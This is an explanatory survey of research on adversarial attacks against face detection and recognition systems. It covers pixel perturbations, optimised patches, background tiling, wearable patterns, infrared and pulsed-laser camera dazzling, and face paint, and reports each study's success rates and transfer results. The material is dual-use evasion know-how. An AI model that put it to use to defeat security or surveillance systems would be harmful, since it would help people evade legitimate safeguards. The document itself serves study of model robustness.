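An attack on a classifier has to change only one answer per picture. A detector scores thousands of candidate windows, many of which overlap the same face, and draws a box if any of them still scores above the detection threshold. Suppose 100 windows cover a face and a perturbation fools each of them 99% of the time. If the windows failed independently, the perturbation would hide the face only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

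Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, found that this protection is weak. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector in which one network proposes windows and another scores them. They trained a separate network to produce the perturbations, so they did not need a new search for each photograph. Its training penalised large changes to the picture and every window that the detector still scored as a face.

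They tested the attack on 600 cropped photographs from the 300-W face dataset. The detector found 597 of the faces before the attack and 3 afterwards, counting a window as a face if the detector was at least 70% confident. Lowering the threshold to 50% recovered only five more faces. The windows evidently don't fail independently, probably because the detector computes one set of features for the whole picture and scores every window from it. A change that weakens the evidence for a face in one window then weakens it in the overlapping ones too.

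Bose and Aarabi describe the changes as "largely imperceptible" but give no figure for their size and report no test on people. They noticed that the changes became easy to see when they gave too much weight to fooling the detector. Saving the altered images as JPEGs at quality 75, a typical setting, raised the share of detected faces only to 5%. The detector found most of the faces again only at very low quality.

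### Crowds as a partial defence

Each picture in that test showed a single face. Also in 2018, Yang, Wiliem and colleagues showed in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* that common attacks work much less well on crowds. They attacked HR, a face detector made up of 25 separate detectors for faces of different sizes. An attack hides a face from HR only if all 25 miss it. They arranged faces in a grid and tried two attacks, one that repeats the gradient-sign step and one based on DeepFool, a method that looks for very small changes.

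| Faces in the picture | Spacing | Hidden by the sign-based attack | Hidden by the DeepFool attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | Close together | 34% | 67.5% |
| 16 | Twice as far apart | 37.5% | 99.7% |
| 81 | Close together | 18.3% | 11.0% |

A window's score depends most on the pixels near its centre, and the influence of other pixels falls off with distance roughly like a bell curve. A perturbation designed to hide one face has a similar shape, so its edges overlap the neighbouring faces and disrupt the perturbations that would have hidden them. DeepFool changes the picture more sparsely, which the researchers say is why extra spacing helped it so much more.

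Siqi Yang and colleagues then confined each perturbation to the area that matters most for detecting its face. This often made the attack two to ten times as successful, so having many faces in an image protects them only against attackers who ignore the interference between perturbations. Following research on classifiers, Yang and colleagues assumed that people don't notice such perturbations.

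### Transfer and compression

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest recent test in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*. They wanted to obstruct face-swapping programs, which must find a victim's face before they can copy it. They attacked five detectors first published between 2017 and 2021, none of which had adversarial training. The attack disturbed the internal values of each detector's base network, the general-purpose image network it is built on, rather than the final face scores.

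They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Without an attack, the five detectors scored between 94.0% and 98.7%, and random noise changed these scores by at most 0.3 points. The table shows the scores when the researchers tested perturbations designed on one detector on that detector and the other four. The last two columns exclude the detector used for the design.

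| Perturbation designed on | Score of the same detector | Scores of RetinaFace and YOLO5Face | Scores of PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 0.6% | 89.8% | 96.4% to 98.4% |
| YOLO5Face | 0.3% | 84.2% | 97.0% to 98.3% |
| PyramidBox | 0.4% | 72.2% to 76.8% | 2.9% to 8.3% |
| S3FD | 3.9% | 66.9% to 77.3% | 16.5% to 20.9% |
| DSFD | 5.0% | 70.3% to 70.6% | 9.4% to 11.3% |

PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD share the base network VGG-16, and perturbations transfer easily among them. RetinaFace and YOLO5Face each use a different, much smaller base network, and perturbations designed on either of them hardly affect the other detectors. Zhu and colleagues suspect that perturbations designed on small networks transfer poorly. That would explain why transfer is better from the large networks to the small ones than the other way round, but the shared base network is the more obvious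 reason why perturbations transfer so easily among the first three detectors. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a company uses therefore can't count on hiding a face from it.

The perturbations survived ordinary processing much better than they transferred. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the scores were still only around 10%. Simulating the processing that Facebook and Twitter apply to uploads left every score below 6%. A network trained to remove adversarial perturbations restored the scores to between 54.5% and 86.2%.

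The position of the perturbation also matters. In video, the average score was 5.5% when the researchers computed a new perturbation for every frame. It rose to 39.9% when they reused the perturbation from an earlier frame, and to 34.5% when they shifted that perturbation to follow the movement.

A low F1 score doesn't necessarily mean that the detector missed the faces. In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) ran an older attack that cut the F1 score of S3FD to 13.4%. The detector still found 2,967 of 3,000 faces, but it also drew 38,235 false boxes. The scores in the table show that the detectors' output became nearly useless, but not how many faces they missed.

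Attacks on classifiers commonly let pixel values change by up to 16 levels. Zhu's group halved this limit because people are sensitive to changes in faces, and assumed that the smaller changes would be imperceptible. In judging whether an image fools only the machine, it matters less whether people notice the added texture than whether they still see a face. Experiments with photographs of objects suggest that they do, since perturbations of 16 levels computed against standard networks rarely changed what people called a picture.

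### Patches in plain view

Some attacks are not designed to be invisible. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) optimised a single square patch to paste onto the forehead of every face. The patch had a quarter of the area of the face's bounding box. The table shows the results on the easiest part of WIDER FACE, a large collection of everyday photographs, with the detector set to report only faces with a confidence score of at least 99%.

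| Patch on each face | Faces found | Boxes that contained a real face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Photograph of another face (three tried) | 30.2% to 39.5% | 51.8% to 98.4% |
| Optimised, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised to avoid false faces | 20.6% | 98.2% |

The noise patch lowered the detector's score by about 18 points just by covering part of the face. Optimisation accounts for the other 52. The researchers did not test people, but the patch left three-quarters of the box uncovered, and participants in the "Face in the Branches" test were nearly perfect with 40% of a face visible against noise. Most of these faces therefore probably belong in the machine-only region.

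The optimised patches came to look like faces, even when the search started from a picture of a lemon or a parachute. This was the researchers' impression, but the detector also drew boxes around the patches and gave them higher confidence scores than the real faces. The training of such detectors may explain why a small false face hides a large real one. A window counts as a face only if its overlap (IoU) with the true box is above 0.6, and as background if it is below 0.4. A window around the whole real face has an IoU of only about 0.25 with the patch inside it. If the detector treats the patch as the face, it should reject the larger window as background.

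That account also fits the results for pasted photographs. The paper correctly concludes that a photograph of a face can't replace an optimised patch, but the photographs lowered the detection rate considerably more than noise did. Patches also transferred between detectors to some extent. Those designed on a version of Faster R-CNN cut the original detector's rate to 3.8%, while those designed on two other detectors left it at about 30%.

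Okano and colleagues tested patches that do not touch the face. They tiled a pattern across the background behind each person, leaving the person unchanged. S3FD then missed 1,033 of 3,000 faces in a collection where faces are small, and 88 of 3,315 in one where they are large. It drew only seven false boxes in the first collection, so it had failed to detect the faces rather than just misplacing their boxes. None of the faces' pixels had changed, so no test on people is needed to show that the faces remained visible. The effect is modest because detectors built to find tiny faces rely on a small area around each one.

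Attacks of this kind can also work in front of a real camera. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019) describes black-and-white patterns that a person wears on the cheeks or on a medical mask. MTCNN consists of three networks in a row, each of which discards image windows that don't look like faces, so an attacker can hide a face by fooling any one of them. The researchers targeted the first network and optimised the patterns over pictures with different head positions, sizes and brightness.

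In videos taken at three distances, the patterns made MTCNN miss the wearer's face, but they did not transfer well to people whose pictures the researchers had not used to design them. The paper reports no human test. Bystanders would certainly notice the patterns, but they would have little trouble recognising a face.

### Light that the camera records and people miss

Pixel changes and patches leave a detector and a human viewer looking at the same picture, but another kind of attack relies on differences between a camera and the eye. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, so a lamp that looks dark to a bystander can leave a bright spot in the photograph. Okano and colleagues cite an earlier design for glasses that use such light to disturb facial features in the recorded picture without interfering with ordinary conversation. The evidence that this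 still works is weak, since Facebook's detector had already found a face behind an infrared visor by 2016.

Cameras also differ from the eye in timing. Many digital cameras read a picture row by row, so a very short flash overexposes only the rows that are collecting light at that moment and leaves a bright stripe. The eye averages light over a much longer time. If a lamp is on for a fraction D of the time, its apparent brightness is

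I_eye = D · I_source

In *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Stein, Hazan and Stern (2025) used this difference against an object classifier, not a face detector. They pointed a pulsed laser at a laptop camera filming a coffee mug. The classifier, a ResNet-50, misnamed the mug in 85% of 254 trials when the laser was on about 0.012% of the time. Longer pulses, with the laser on 0.84% of the time, raised the success rate to about 98%.

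The researchers calculated from published formulas for glare and contrast that the light would be invisible at the weaker setting to observers more than about 5 degrees off the camera's axis, and at the stronger setting to observers at 15 degrees. They did not ask anyone whether they could see it.

Even if the calculation is right, it applies only to people at the scene. Anyone who looks at the recording will see the stripes, and the human label depends on whether those viewers still see a mug. They probably do, because the pulses spoil only some of the rows, but the study did not test that either. Bystanders miss the attack because the eye and the camera work differently, but the classifier's mistake still depends on a pattern visible in the image.

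### Faces that only the detector finds

An attack that hides a face has to make the detector reject every window on it, while one that creates a false face needs the detector to accept only one window. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, looked for pictures in which the Viola-Jones detector finds a face but people don't.

They began by blending a photograph of a face with a picture of granite. Viola-Jones stopped detecting the face once the mixture contained more than 16% granite, while the two researchers could still see it until the mixture reached 58%. The thresholds were 8% and 74% for sand, and 45% and 95% for plain grey. Blending produced the usual machine-only error, where the detector misses a face that people can see, but no false faces.

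A guided search did better by moving one randomly chosen pixel at a time closer to the covering picture and keeping the change only if Viola-Jones still found the face. When the covering picture was granite, sand or plain white, the final images didn't stand out as faces to the researchers. This is possible partly because each of the detector's tests compares the average brightness of two rectangles, and those averages can stay almost the same while the details that people recognise disappear.

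These images stopped working when the researchers showed them on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam. The researchers therefore added a simulation of the camera's blur, noise and loss of contrast to the search, and required the detector to find the face in all ten simulated recordings. The detector found a face in 97% of real webcam frames of one resulting image, which they compare to abstract art made of dots. This image was less well disguised than the earlier ones. The same method failed with granite because the detector stopped finding the face in the webcam pictures while the researchers could still see it.

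The search started from a photograph of a face, so the successful images fall in the human-only region. As with the redrawn digits, people are right about the picture as it stands and the machine is wrong. But McCoyd and Wagner were the only judges. Knowing where each face had been should have made it easier for them to see, but they also had an interest in not seeing it. Viola-Jones is also an old detector that doesn't use a neural network. The false faces that a neural detector found in the 2019 patch study are less clearly machine-only mistakes, because those patches looked somewhat like faces to the researchers too.

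### Hiding a face or hiding a name

Many recent attacks on face systems leave detection alone and target recognition. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) writes the usual goal as

maximise D( f(x + δ), f(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f(x) is the list of numbers that the recogniser computes for face x, and D is the distance between two such lists. If the attack succeeds, the system still finds a face but takes it for someone else's. The original label is now a person's name, so a single picture can be a success for the detector and an error for the recogniser.

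Evading detection can conflict with impersonating someone, because some security systems raise an alarm if they find no face. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, optimised patterns in the shape of glasses frames to attack face detection and recognition together. Some patterns kept the face detectable to MTCNN while changing or concealing the identity, and others defeated both detection and recognition. The attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time, measured by the two networks' outputs rather than by what people saw, but the researchers tested each type of attack on only five people, with five photographs each, and on the same networks they had used to design the patterns.

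Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues ran a larger test with face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). They used RetinaFace to find and align each face, then optimised simple stripes and chevrons to confuse recognition networks. The patterns were therefore designed for faces that a detector had already found. The team painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, some without paint.

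Ten recognition networks matched photographs of the same unpainted person with an average accuracy of 99.5%. Painting on a random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, and the best optimised pattern lowered it to 80.2%. With the best pattern, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 97.2% across the networks. Real paint was much less effective than the simulation had suggested. When an image generator added the same pattern to existing photographs, average accuracy was 26.2%.

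In the paper's "human evaluation", volunteers wore the paint but did not judge the pictures. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that a person would recognise the face in one of their generated examples, but they did not test this. That assumption is riskier for recognition than for detection. Anyone can see that a painted face is a face, but people make mistakes when they match photographs of strangers, and stripes across the cheeks could easily cause more. Some of the pictures that fooled the networks may therefore belong in the shared region.
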